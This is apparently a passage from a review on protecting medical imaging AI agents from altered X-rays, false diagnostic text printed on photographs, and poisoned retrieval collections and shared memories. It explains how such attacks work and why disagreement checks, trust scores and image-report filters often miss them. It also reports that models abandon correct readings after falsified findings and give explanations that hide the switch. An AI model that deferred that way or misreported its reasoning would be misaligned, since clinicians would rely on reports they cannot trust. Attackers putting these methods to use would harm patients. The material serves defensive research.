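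The test required a checker to use both the report and the image scores. Each test group paired two real reports, one that affirmed a finding and one that didn't, with a high-scoring and a low-scoring X-ray from other patients. Two of the four pairs were consistent and two weren't, so a checker that used only the report or only the scores would get half of them right. On 131 such groups, RAD-LINTER judged 98.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for a program that matched keywords and negations. On a harder set, which included reports that automatic labelling tools interpreted differently, RAD-LINTER scored 93.4% and the keyword program 75.3%. The same language model without special training scored about 50%.

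A language model can compare a report with image evidence very accurately once another program has turned the image into numbers. This is close to the original method, which compared text with text. But the study measured agreement with the classifier's scores, and Cheng and colleagues stress that either the report or the classifier may be wrong. Errors in interpreting the image now occur in the classifier, and the model can't check findings other than the nine the classifier covers.

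*Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate model to check each finding, and where the report places it, against the image. The checker's assessments of machine-written reports had a concordance of 0.997 with assessments based on the true findings, where 1 is perfect agreement. *CheXPoT* (2026) uses an image classifier to verify and correct VLM-written reports. Both look for a report generator's own mistakes, which may differ from claims an attacker has chosen.

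*Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) comes closest to separating findings from judgements. A VLM writes its findings and its impression of a chest X-ray in separate sections, and a logic solver uses a fixed set of clinical rules to check whether the impression follows from the findings. This could expose an unjustifiably reassuring impression. The solver can't check the findings against the X-ray itself, so a nodule missing from the findings would also be missing from the proof.

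A separate image classifier suits the false-note case because it doesn't read the note, so the note can't influence it. In the altered-film case, the classifier would detect no nodule and give a low score, and a checker like RAD-LINTER would flag the doctor's accurate letter as the error. Cheng and colleagues intend a clinician to review each flag before anyone treats it as a mistake. The clinician would then still have the doctor's warning, which automatic deletion would have removed.

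## Do extra tools and second opinions catch an altered image?

Extra tools and second opinions can catch an altered image only if the alteration fools some of them and not others. When researchers printed false diagnoses on photographs of skin lesions, a dermatology agent's search tool and its reasoning model were often wrong together. Comparing their answers could have exposed at most 29% or 57% of the faulty cases, depending on the order in which the agent processed the photograph.

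### Why more tools might help

Comparing the outputs of different tools can reveal mistakes. In an example from *RadAgents* (2025), a segmentation tool places the windpipe in the middle of a chest X-ray, but a model that answers questions about images describes it as shifted to the right. The agent retrieves three similar cases, finds the same shift in two of them, and concludes that the patient's position probably caused the segmentation tool's error.

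Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues (2026), in *RadAgent*, tested whether tools also protect against false text. They gave an agent ten tools for reading chest CT scans and compared it with CT-Chat, the VLM that writes the agent's first draft. They added a false hint to each request about 1,000 sampled scans, such as a suggestion that the arteries were calcified. The agent kept 83.7% of its originally correct answers, compared with 58.9% for CT-Chat.

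The scans in that test were genuine, so the tools could provide accurate evidence against the hint. If someone has painted the nodule out of our transferred X-ray, the segmentation tool outlines normal lung, the search returns normal X-rays and the VLM reports clear lungs. The three results agree because they all come from the same altered film.

A supervising model that re-examines an attacked scan has this problem, and so do text-only teams whose agents all read the same poisoned record. In one test in *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026), debate between such agents raised the error rate from 50.0% to 59.5%.

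### One photograph, two answers

*Coupled or Independent?*, by Paul, Shovo and colleagues, measures how often two parts of an imaging agent fail together. Their agent decides whether a skin lesion is cancer:

1. A segmentation program outlines the lesion.
2. An image encoder called BiomedCLIP finds the five most similar photographs in a library of 1,609. The majority diagnosis among them is the search tool's answer.
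3. A VLM examines the photograph and the retrieved cases, calls tools again if it needs to, and gives the final answer.

The researchers built two versions that differ only in the image used to search the library. One uses the full photograph, and the other uses a crop of the lesion. They ran both versions with two small, older VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-Med-7B, on 344 photographs of 206 patients in Brazil, and averaged the results.

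The attack was faint text printed across the lesion. It gave no orders, but stated a diagnosis or biopsy result that contradicted the truth. Each attacked photograph then had one of five outcomes:

| Outcome | Search tool | VLM | Do the answers differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | Right | Right | No |
| Tool-only error | Wrong | Right | Yes |
| VLM-only error | Right | Wrong | Yes |
| Joint error, same answer | Wrong | Wrong | No |
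| Joint error, different answers | Wrong | Wrong | Yes, but this cannot happen here |

The last outcome is impossible because the agent chooses between only two answers, "cancer" and "not cancer". If both components are wrong, they must have given the same wrong answer, so they agree.

This limits what a comparison of the answers can detect. Let t be the share of cases with a tool-only error, v the share with a VLM-only error and j the share with a joint error. Comparison exposes every case of the first two kinds and none of the third, so among the cases with any error it detects

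R = (t + v) / (t + v + j)

However cleverly a developer designs the rest of the check, comparing the two answers can't detect a larger share than this. Here are the results per 1,000 attacked photographs, worked back from the study's rounded percentages:

| | Search with the crop | Search with the full photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Both components right | 225 | 186 |
| One component wrong | 225 | 464 |
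| Both components wrong | 550 | 350 |
| Detectable share of faulty cases | 225 of 775 (29%) | 464 of 814 (57%) |

Under attack, the final answers were about equally bad in both versions, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on cancers and on other lesions) of 25% with the crop and 27% with the full photograph. The order mainly affected whether the search tool was also wrong. Without an attack, the two versions scored 77.2% and 76.6%, so a hospital that tested only on unaltered images would see no reason to prefer either.

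Paul and colleagues repeated the test on 309 photographs from Argentina, still searching the Brazilian library. Joint errors occurred in 49% of cases with the crop and 31% with the full photograph, a gap similar to that in the first test.

### Why cropping first hides the error

BiomedCLIP shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels before reading it. In one example from the study, shrinking a full photograph left the letters printed on the lesion 2.6 pixels tall, too small for the encoder to read reliably. When the agent cropped the lesion first, the same letters were 9.1 pixels tall. In tests at a range of sizes, the text's influence rose steeply between these two heights.

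The encoder appears to respond to what the words mean. It represents images and phrases in the same space, so the researchers could measure whether adding the text moved a photograph closer to the printed phrase than to unrelated phrases. The text clearly did this in all three encoders they tried. Neutral text of the same size had no detectable effect of this kind. Neither did blurring or compression, although they changed the photograph's position in the space by nearly as much overall.

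Text that called a lesion harmless raised the share of non-cancerous cases among the five retrieved photographs by 37 percentage points with the crop and by 10 points with the full photograph.

Text in the margin of the photograph caused joint errors in at most 9% of cases in either version, because the crop cuts it off and shrinking the full photograph makes it illegible. Cropping protects against text beside a lesion but makes text on the lesion more dangerous. If our agent enlarges the region around the nodule, it will cut off the small print in the X-ray's margin but magnify anything written over the lung.

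*RedPhys* (2026) tests agents on images of the physical world. It similarly found that some attacks succeeded up to 8 percentage points more often against an agent that could zoom in, because zooming brought the planted content back into view.

An attacker could get around a search with the full photograph by using larger letters, which would survive the shrinking. An agent could instead search both ways and treat a large difference between the results as a warning. Paul and colleagues did not test this, and genuine differences between a lesion and its surroundings might cause many false alarms.

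### More tools, more confident mistakes

The researchers also compared the agent with the VLM working alone. They ran each case five times and counted a "confident" mistake when at least four runs gave the same wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of cases with such a mistake.

| | VLM alone | Agent, full photograph | Agent, crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| False text on the lesion | 29 | 38 | 44 |
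| Blur or compression | 18 | 19 | 19 |

The amplification factor divides the increase in the agent's mistakes by the increase in the VLM's. For the version that crops first, it is

(44 − 5) / (29 − 6) ≈ 1.7

so the same attack caused about 70% more additional confident mistakes in the agent than in the VLM alone. With the full photograph, the factor was 1.43. For blur and compression, it was 1.17 in both versions, with a margin of error that included 1, so the study found no clear amplification. These faults contain no words that could push the search tool and the VLM towards the same wrong answer.

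Much of the harm came through the search tool. Removing only that tool cut confident mistakes from 44% to 31% in the version that crops first, close to the rate for the VLM alone. Joint errors (counted against the search tool's original answers) fell from 55% to 38%. The VLM reads the retrieved cases before it answers, so its answer was not an independent second opinion on them.

The agent's stated confidence gave no warning. When the agent cropped the image first, its stated confidence under attack averaged 86%, although most of its answers were wrong.

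### What a disagreement check can do

Paul and colleagues built a check that flags a case if the two answers differ or if simple image statistics, such as sharpness, look unusual. When a case is flagged, the vision-language model (VLM) answers again without the search results. If its answer is consistent across repeated runs, that answer replaces the first. Otherwise the agent gives no answer.

The check worked fairly well with the full photograph. Confident mistakes fell from 38% to 16% of answered cases, and the agent answered 82% of cases. With the crop, confident mistakes fell only from 44% to 40%, and the agent answered 88% of cases. The check flagged 11% of joint errors, and it found all of those it flagged through the image statistics. Making the agent abstain more often hardly helped with the crop, because the wrong answers looked as consistent as the right ones.

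A program that only looks for writing did much better. When set to flag 5% of clean photographs, it caught 83% of the attacked ones, including 87% of the joint errors in the version that crops first. It examines the same picture as the other components but doesn't interpret the lesion, so a false diagnosis can't affect it in the same way. It would miss a painted-out nodule because that change involves no text. If attacks are rare, almost all its alarms will be false, as the earlier example with the same detection rates showed.

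All these figures come from a severe test. The attacker knew each diagnosis and wrote the opposite, and the agent used the one of three encoders that text affected most. The photographs showed only skin, so the percentages may not hold for X-rays, but the proof applies to any agent that compares two yes-or-no answers about one image.

### Teams that share an image

Attacks on larger teams of agents outside medicine also produce shared errors. In *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system with a coordinating agent, six specialists (for tasks such as object detection and segmentation) and 13 tools. They attacked it on 5,984 questions about everyday photographs, using five models, all now old. They measured attack success as the share of questions that the system answered correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

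When the attack was only in the image, it succeeded in 29.5% to 57.7% of cases, depending on the model and how the agents reasoned. Having the agents review their own work lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 57.7% to 47.2% but made no real difference to GPT-4o (41.8% and 43.0%).

Zhou and colleagues also found that when the attack altered the image, the question or both, several agents made the same or matching mistakes in 58.8% of failures, while the mistake stayed within one agent in 40.9%. Most of these failures would therefore probably look like agreement. Attacks on the agents' messages to one another produced shared mistakes less often (49.8%).

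An altered image can also spread from one agent to others. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents chatting in pairs, all running on LLaVA-1.5. Placing one adversarial image in a single agent's memory was enough to make almost all of them behave harmfully. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) notes that such an attack spreads more easily when every agent uses the same model. A hospital would have far fewer agents, but it may well run them all on one model.

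A team of agents can agree on a misread image even without an attacker. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined 14,400 runs of six medical multi-agent systems on text and image questions. In one run, an agent first chose the right answer about a pathology image but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on this description, and the team unanimously agreed on the wrong answer.

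An automated auditor found unsupported observations in 16.6% of all runs and in 36.1% of runs on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions. In 98.4% of runs, at least one agent repeated an earlier view instead of re-examining the evidence. The auditor was somewhat stricter than the medical experts who checked it, so these rates may be too high.

The systems also gave too much weight to job titles. On the image datasets, the final step accepted a view because of the agent's assigned role in 41–48% of runs, compared with under 25% on the text datasets. With one pelvic CT scan, two specialist agents kept the same answer, but the system switched to the answer of the agent labelled "Radiology", even though the label gives an agent no better view of the scan. Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians to count a later agent as a second opinion only if it re-examines the source and adds something new.

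Part of the problem may be that agents describe images to one another in words. *Visual Multi-Agent System* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that later agents pay less attention to the image and amplify the first agent's mistake. Passing on selected visual tokens reduced this effect.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

How often two models fail together depends on their error rates, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation ρ between their errors:

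probability that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each miss 20% of nodules. If their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), both miss the same nodule in 4% of cases. This rises to 12% with a correlation of 0.5 and 20% with perfect correlation, when the second model catches none of the nodules the first one misses.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used this formula on 15 open models judging written claims to test the common advice to choose a checker from a different model family. With one method of reading a model's verdict from its internal state, choosing a different family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' accuracy mattered at least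 as much as their family.

Vision-language models (VLMs) also share errors. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) estimated that 17 VLMs from eight families were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters on general images. On 1.5–6.5% of questions, the majority was wrong even though the best model was right.

Voting can also make a system miss more true findings. In *HalluCXR* (2026), six models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, looked for findings on chest X-rays. When one model's report was enough to accept a finding, the system missed 12% of true findings. Requiring three models to agree cut the rate of invented findings from 33% to 5%, but raised the share of missed ones to 53%. An attacker trying to hide a nodule would benefit from this rule, because fooling four of the six models would be enough.

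Using the same model twice is weaker still. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six open VLMs check answers to medical image questions. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Each was more likely to accept its own mistakes than those of other models, even though it wasn't told which model had written the answer. Hiding the first answer and asking the model to answer the question again didn't fix this, because in 79.0% of the wrong cases it made the same or a compatible error.

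Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower check. The model first produces an alternative answer and identifies a visible feature that would distinguish it from the original. A fresh copy of the model looks for that feature without seeing either answer, and the original is kept or rejected based on what the copy finds. This lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that hid the original answer. But if someone has removed the feature from the image, the fresh copy will correctly report that it is absent, and the check will miss the alteration.

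A second model might be more useful against a pixel perturbation, because an attacker who tunes the pixels to fool one model may not fool another. But this protection would be uncertain, since perturbations computed on freely available encoders have misled other medical models. Nobody appears to have measured how often such a perturbation fools both an agent's tools and its VLM.

### Which tool should the agent trust?

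When tools disagree, the agent has to decide which one is right. In *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, Huai, Yang and Li (2026) trained an agent to do this for chest X-rays. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and used two medical vision-language models, MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B, as tools. When the tools conflicted during training, the agent tried trusting one or the other and received a reward if its final answer was correct. It learned which tool tended to be right on each kind of question.

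On 618 multiple-choice questions, the trained agent scored 73.8%, compared with 70.2% for the better tool alone. When the tools conflicted and at least one was right, the agent chose a correct answer 63.8% of the time. An untrained agent with the same tools did so 54.0% of the time, and a coin toss would give about 50%. Training helps, but the trained agent still chose a wrong answer in more than a third of these conflicts.

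Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, trained an agent to choose among a larger set of imperfect tools. The agent earned an extra reward when it was right but most of the tools it had called were wrong, and a penalty when it was wrong but most of them were right. They also trained it on more of the cases where tools disagreed, because it could learn from these when to trust each tool. Its average accuracy across two kinds of task was 7.5% higher than that of the comparison methods. The agent learned little from cases where every tool was wrong.

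Neither study tested attacks. An altered image could make every tool wrong in many cases where the tools would ordinarily disagree, leaving the agent no correct answer to choose. It could also affect only the tool the agent has learned to trust. Measuring the tools' reliability on unaltered X-rays wouldn't reveal either problem.

An agent may also accept a tool's wrong result over its own correct reading. In *ToolGate* (2026), when an agent had the right answer about a general image and a tool then returned a wrong result, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 13.9% of cases. That estimate is rough because another model labelled which tool results were wrong, and its labels varied between runs.

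*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) examined this in radiology with four Claude models, most of which now have successors. Each model answered yes/no questions about 20 images, then received a false finding, either from an analysis tool it could call or in a message that attributed it to a radiologist. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

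| Model | Correct answers at the start | Abandoned after false tool result | Abandoned after false radiologist's remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 83% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 43% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 20% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 8% | 77% |

The later models resisted the tool but not the supposed radiologist. They resisted the tool partly because they neglected it. Sonnet 5 called it in only 8 of the 15 cases. Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's finding was true or false, so it would probably have ignored a useful correction too. The experiment doesn't establish that the word "radiologist" made the difference, because the supposed radiologist's remark also came as an ordinary message, while the tool's finding came as structured data.

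The models' explanations hid the change. Opus 5 first described a patient's diaphragm as normally curved. After the false remark, it reported that the diaphragm had lost its curve and the lungs were overinflated, citing the image as evidence. A clinician who read only the second explanation would think the model had independently confirmed the radiologist's finding.

An instruction to check the tool's findings against the image lowered Haiku's rate from 83% to 50%, but there were so few cases that this could be chance.

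### What would make a check independent?

One option is to compare more detailed answers. Suppose our dermatology agent chose among six diagnoses instead of two. Two wrong components could then disagree with each other. If each picked one of the five wrong diagnoses at random, they would differ four times out of five. In the version that crops first, this would make 440 of the 550 joint errors detectable and raise the detectable share of faulty cases from 29% to 86%, assuming the number of each kind of error stayed the same.

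An attack that names a diagnosis would push both components towards that diagnosis. If both gave it, they would still agree, and the detectable share would stay at 29%. Paul and colleagues had six diagnoses in their data but did not test this comparison, so the true figure could lie anywhere between these extremes.

Even without an attack, different models tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one large set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Pairs of more accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often.

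*ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) found similar agreement on medical images. It tested seven systems on 32 difficult cases, mostly orthopaedic: ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Fable 5, Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek Vision, Sarvam 105B and Perplexity Sonar 2.0. All seven missed the same second fracture on one hip X-ray, and a majority chose the same wrong option on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases. These results probably overstate how often systems make the same mistake in ordinary practice, because the researchers chose cases they expected to mislead models and used some of the systems' earlier mistakes as wrong options.

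More detailed labels help even less when the error is a missed finding. "No nodule" is a single answer, however many diseases are on the list, so two components that both miss the nodule will still agree.

The other option is to add evidence that the attacker hasn't altered. For the transferred X-ray, this could come from several places:

| Additional evidence | How it could expose the painted-out nodule | When it would fail |
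|---|---|---|
| Last year's X-ray | It shows the nodule, which should not have vanished without explanation | The nodule is new, or the attacker altered both films |
| Laboratory results | An abnormal result gives a reason to look further | The results are normal, or have another explanation |
| A new X-ray or CT scan | It shows the nodule directly | The attacker can also alter the new image, or the model misses the nodule |

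No one appears to have tested whether an agent with any of this evidence would detect an altered image. Paul and colleagues recommend evidence from outside the image but did not test it either. An earlier X-ray is easy to obtain, but a copy on the same disc offers little protection, because anyone who could alter one X-ray could probably alter the other. Laboratory results usually come from a different system, so an attacker is less likely to control them as well, but these results rarely show whether a particular nodule exists.

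A new image taken at the receiving hospital would be the strongest check against tampering with the disc. It takes time and exposes the patient to more radiation, so a hospital couldn't repeat every transferred X-ray. It could repeat one when the letter and the X-ray conflict, or when the agent's answer would end the investigation of a suspected cancer. As with written notes, the agent should read the new image before it sees the old one or its own earlier report.

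## What happens to defences for retrieval and memory when stored cases include images?

Checks designed for stored text can miss a poisoned case if its report reads normally. Comparing each report with its image has so far helped only a little. In one medical test, this comparison reduced the share of searches that returned a poisoned case among the top five results from 76% to 58%.

### How one entry reaches many patients

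When our agent reads the transferred X-ray, it may look up similar earlier cases and add their reports to its prompt. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation. An encoder Φ turns the new X-ray q and each stored case d into vectors, and the agent scores each case by the angle between them:

score(q, d) = cos(Φ(q), Φ(d))

The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The agent reads the k cases with the highest scores, where k is usually small, such as three or five.

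An agent with a memory also stores the questions it is asked and the answers it gives, then retrieves them as examples when someone asks something similar. A false entry in a shared memory can therefore affect every later patient with a similar case, whereas a false note in one patient's record mainly endangers that patient.

### Trust scores for text memories

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that answer questions about electronic health records and share one memory among all staff. The attacker is an ordinary user who asks questions that falsely state that one patient's data has moved to another patient's number. If the agent stores this claim, another staff member who asks about the first patient may get the second patient's data.

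When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against Llama-3.1-8B, both old models. When it started with six correct entries, two of them about the same patient, the rates fell to 7% and 0%, apparently because the agent retrieved correct examples as well as false ones. Retrieving ten entries instead of three raised the rates to 38% and 27%. Correct entries therefore offer some protection, but a newly admitted patient has no correct entries yet.

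The researchers also built a defence for the memory:

1. Before storing an entry, the software gives it a trust score from 0 to 1. The score combines several signals, including whether the agent's code is safe, whether the answer fits the question and matches the known correct answer, and whether the entry contains typical attack phrases.
2. The software stores only entries with a high enough score.
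3. When the agent searches its memory, the software lowers the trust of older entries. It skips any that fall below a threshold or match a known attack pattern.
4. It ranks the remaining entries by both trust and similarity to the question.

The defence failed in opposite ways on two old models. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidate entries, which kept out false ones but left the agent with an empty, useless memory. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it stored 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those 82 contained the attack.

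With Gemini, all 82 stored entries had a trust score of exactly 1.0, so no threshold could have separated the 54 poisoned entries from the 28 harmless ones. The more careful threshold calibration that Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues recommend would not have helped. The same model both answered the questions and helped to score the answers, so an attack that misled the model could also receive a high score.

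Lowering trust over time doesn't separate true entries from false ones either. If trust halves every 90 days, an entry that starts at 1.0 stays above a threshold of 0.5 for 90 days, whether it is true or false. The correct entries that protect against the attack expire at the same rate as the false ones.

The researchers also suggest checking entries against a trusted database. This could work for a patient number, which a hospital can look up. It is harder for an X-ray, because the only record of what the image shows may be the report under suspicion.

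### What an image changes

Many medical systems search stored cases by comparing only the images, so the wording of a report doesn't affect whether the agent finds it. A stored report can also be false even though its X-ray is genuine. Filters that check text and images separately miss this, because the report is fluent and contains no instructions, the X-ray is real, and the error appears only when the two are compared.

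An altered image can also put false text into a memory without the attacker writing any. In *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026) slightly altered the pixels of images that users shared with general-purpose assistants. The assistant's own model then described the altered image incorrectly, and the memory stored that description. The table shows average results for four memory systems running on GPT-4o-mini. Attack success is the share of later questions whose answers contained the false claim.

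| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.9% |
| A language model judges the description before storage | 35.9% |
| Blurring the image before the model describes it | 15.6% |
| JPEG compression before the model describes it | 18.8% |

The judge had no effect because it received only a plausible description. Blurring and compression worked better because they disrupted the perturbation before the model wrote anything. The rates for each system are multiples of one sixteenth, so they probably come from only 16 questions each. The difference between blurring and compression is therefore not meaningful.

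General safety filters also give limited protection. In *MemVenom*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) attacked web agents by planting memories that contained both text and images. LlamaGuard, a filter for harmful content, lowered attack success from 94% to 76% on one agent and from 80% to 51% on another.

### Poisoned pairs of X-rays and reports

In *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?* (August 2025), Zuo, Liu and colleagues tested how poisoned cases affect answers about chest X-rays. They assumed that an attacker can't open the hospital's collection directly but can contribute to its regular updates. The attacks used false reports, X-rays made with an image generator, and pairs in which the image and report contradict each other but the search software still rates them as related.

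The experiments used two public collections, IU-Xray and MIMIC-CXR, and two older models, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and Qwen-VL. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. The poisoned rows show results at 35% poisoning, the higher of the two levels tested.

| Stored cases | LLaVA-Med, IU-Xray | LLaVA-Med, MIMIC-CXR | Qwen-VL, IU-Xray | Qwen-VL, MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
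| No retrieval | 58.0 | 88.4 | 53.6 | 75.5 |
| Clean | 79.0 | 91.5 | 72.5 | 86.0 |
| False text | 53.7 | 86.3 | 60.4 | 72.3 |
| False images | 67.2 | 84.2 | 64.1 | 76.5 |
| Mixed attack | 51.4 | 74.9 | 57.4 | 68.2 |

In three of the four columns, the model performed worse under the mixed attack than without retrieval. At the lower level of 15%, the attack had already removed nearly all the benefit of retrieval for LLaVA-Med on IU-Xray (59.3, compared with 58.0 without retrieval).

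Zuo and colleagues attribute the worst damage to contradictions between image and report. But in their tables they don't report that attack separately from the mixed one, so its effect is unclear. Tampering with a few discs would also fall far short of a 35% poisoning level.

*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needed much less. It poisoned under 1% of the stored cases, and the researchers didn't need to know what anyone would ask. Chest X-rays look alike, so their vectors form tight groups. For each of 40 groups, the researchers perturbed one image to resemble a typical member, which brought it close to many future X-rays. They also rewrote the image's report to be wrong but believable, for example by changing the severity of a finding or replacing the diagnosis with a similar-looking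 disease.

They tested five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, all since superseded. The models answered multiple-choice questions about MIMIC-CXR, scored on a scale where guessing earns 0 and perfect accuracy earns 100. GPT-5 scored 81 with clean cases and 70–72 with the poisoned collection, slightly below its 75 without retrieval. It scored 44 on the questions where the agent retrieved a poisoned case. Those questions may have been harder than average, but the gap suggests the model often followed the false report.

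### Does comparing the image with the report help?

Yang and colleagues tried seven filters on the IU-Xray collection. The table shows how often a search returned at least one poisoned case.

| Filter | In the top result | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 75.9% |
| Remove unusual or near-duplicate images | 30.9% | 72.9% |
| Remove unusual or near-duplicate reports | 33.3% | 75.9% |
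| Remove pairs whose image and report vectors differ | 29.9% | 57.9% |
| Remove reports with unnatural wording | 30.7% | 74.1% |
| Remove results unlike the other results | 29.6% | 74.1% |
| Remove results with suspiciously high scores | 25.2% | 70.4% |
| Remove results with low scores | 32.6% | 73.2% |

Comparing the image with the report helped most in the top five results, but it hardly changed the top result, which is the one the agent uses if it reads only one case. Filters that look for unusual items failed because the attack makes its images typical.

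Comparing an image with a text is a weak check partly because it measures whether they cover similar topics, and a false report can cover the same topic as the image. According to *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025), CLIP-style encoders can give "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion" very similar vectors because the phrases share most of their words. A report that denies a finding may therefore match an image that shows it.

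Some attacks create no contradiction between an image and its caption. In *FAIRP* (2026), the caption of the poisoned image stays correct, and the perturbation only makes the search return the image for the wrong questions.

Human reviewers may not do much better if they read only the text. Yang and colleagues asked two doctoral students in medicine to find the altered reports among 200. Their average F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.49 when 20 reports were altered and 0.09 when two were. Part of that drop occurs because the same number of false alarms lowers F1 more when there are fewer altered reports to find. Without the X-rays, the students also could not spot a well-written report attached to the wrong image.

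### Retraining the search

A different defence changes the encoder so that poisoned cases rank lower. In *DSPrompt*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) added a small number of trainable vectors to each layer of an existing encoder. They trained these vectors by repeatedly creating new poisoned entries that scored highly, then adjusting the vectors to rank those entries lower while keeping genuine ones in place.

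The defence reduced attack success from 81% to 7% on a collection of photographs of places. On another collection, it reduced success from 60% to 12% against a type of attack that was not used in training and that keeps the image and text consistent. Searching and answering took 1.85 times as long with the defence. The researchers did not test medical images, whose tight grouping might make poisoned and genuine cases harder to separate.

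The method removes similarity created by a perturbation. In the test on photographs of places, the average score of poisoned entries fell from 0.68 to 0.53, while that of genuine ones fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. An unaltered X-ray with a false report really is similar to the patient's X-ray, so this defence would probably leave it near the top of the ranking.

Retrieving more cases can dilute a false case that already ranks first, but it can also bring in false cases that would otherwise rank too low to reach the model. In *Vis-Poison* (2026), which covered 180 searches of general images where the poisoned image ranked first, giving the model three images instead of one lowered average attack success only from 70.6% to 63.1%. In the health-record study, retrieving more entries made attacks more successful because lower-ranked false entries now reached the model.

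### A collapsed lung with a normal report

Suppose a hospital's collection of past cases contains a real X-ray of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) that an attacker has paired with a report of clear lungs. When a patient with a collapsed lung later arrives, the agent retrieves the old case because the two X-rays look alike, and the report suggests that this appearance is normal. The attacker didn't need to perturb the image, because it already resembles the X-rays of the patients whom the false report could harm.

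No one appears to have tested a full set of defences on such a case, but the studies above suggest how each would work.

The report would probably get a high text trust score because it is fluent, relevant and free of attack phrases. Checking its judgements against its findings wouldn't help, because "no pneumothorax" is itself a finding. The score would be low only if the software already had the correct answer, as it did in the health-record experiments.

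An image-report check that compares vectors might miss the word "no". RAD-LINTER, the checker described earlier that compares a report with an image classifier's scores, is better suited to catching this error. It treats scores above 0.6 as high and those below 0.2 as low. If the classifier gives pneumothorax a score of 0.8 and the report denies it, the checker should flag the case. If the pneumothorax is small and the score is 0.4, the case passes. A perturbation that lowers the score enough would also let the case pass.

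Cheng and colleagues found that RAD-LINTER flagged 97.7% of inconsistent pairs and 0.6% of consistent ones. For high scores paired with a missing or denied finding, as in this example, a simple keyword program did about as well (98.2%, versus 97.4% for RAD-LINTER). The main test included no cases of pneumothorax and no attacked images, and it used only clearly high or clearly low scores for the relevant finding.

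If those rates held for a collection of 100,000 cases with ten poisoned ones, the checker would flag about 600 genuine cases and nearly all the poisoned ones. About one flag in 60 would mark a poisoned case, but staff could review the flags once, when they build the collection, instead of handling new alarms every day.

Setting a flagged case aside also does less harm than deleting a warning from a patient's own record, since the hospital loses only one reference case. But the checker would tend to remove cases in which a radiologist was right and the classifier was wrong, and these may be the most useful examples for an agent.

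A check of origin doesn't need to interpret the X-ray at all. It asks who supplied the image and the report, when they did so, and whether both belong to the same examination. If an attacker attached another patient's normal report, the examination numbers should differ. If an outside contributor supplied the whole pair, the hospital could exclude it, at the price of also losing genuine outside cases. But if someone with permission to edit reports changed this one, or the original radiologist simply missed the collapse, the origin would look perfectly in order. (Signing image files, which the next section covers, has the same limit.)

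Zuo and colleagues recommend signed records of origin and the ability to restore an earlier version of the collection, but they tested neither. These would help most after someone discovers the false report, because staff could then find and remove other entries from the same source.

Removing the original entry may not be enough if the agent also has a memory. After wrongly reporting clear lungs for the breathless patient, the agent may store that X-ray and its own report as a new case. This new entry would pass the origin check because it comes from the hospital's own system and its image and report belong to the same examination. To trace the error, the hospital would also need a record of which earlier cases the agent retrieved when it wrote each report.

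## Which safeguards outside the model still work?

Limits on an agent's actions work as well against an attack in an image as against one in text, because they don't depend on what the model has read. They can stop our agent from emailing a patient's record to a stranger or ordering a drug, but not from reporting clear lungs when the patient has a nodule, because the agent has to be allowed to write reports. Digital signatures can expose an X-ray that someone altered on the disc, but few scanners produce them. Human reviewers often miss well-made alterations.

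### Giving the agent fewer tools

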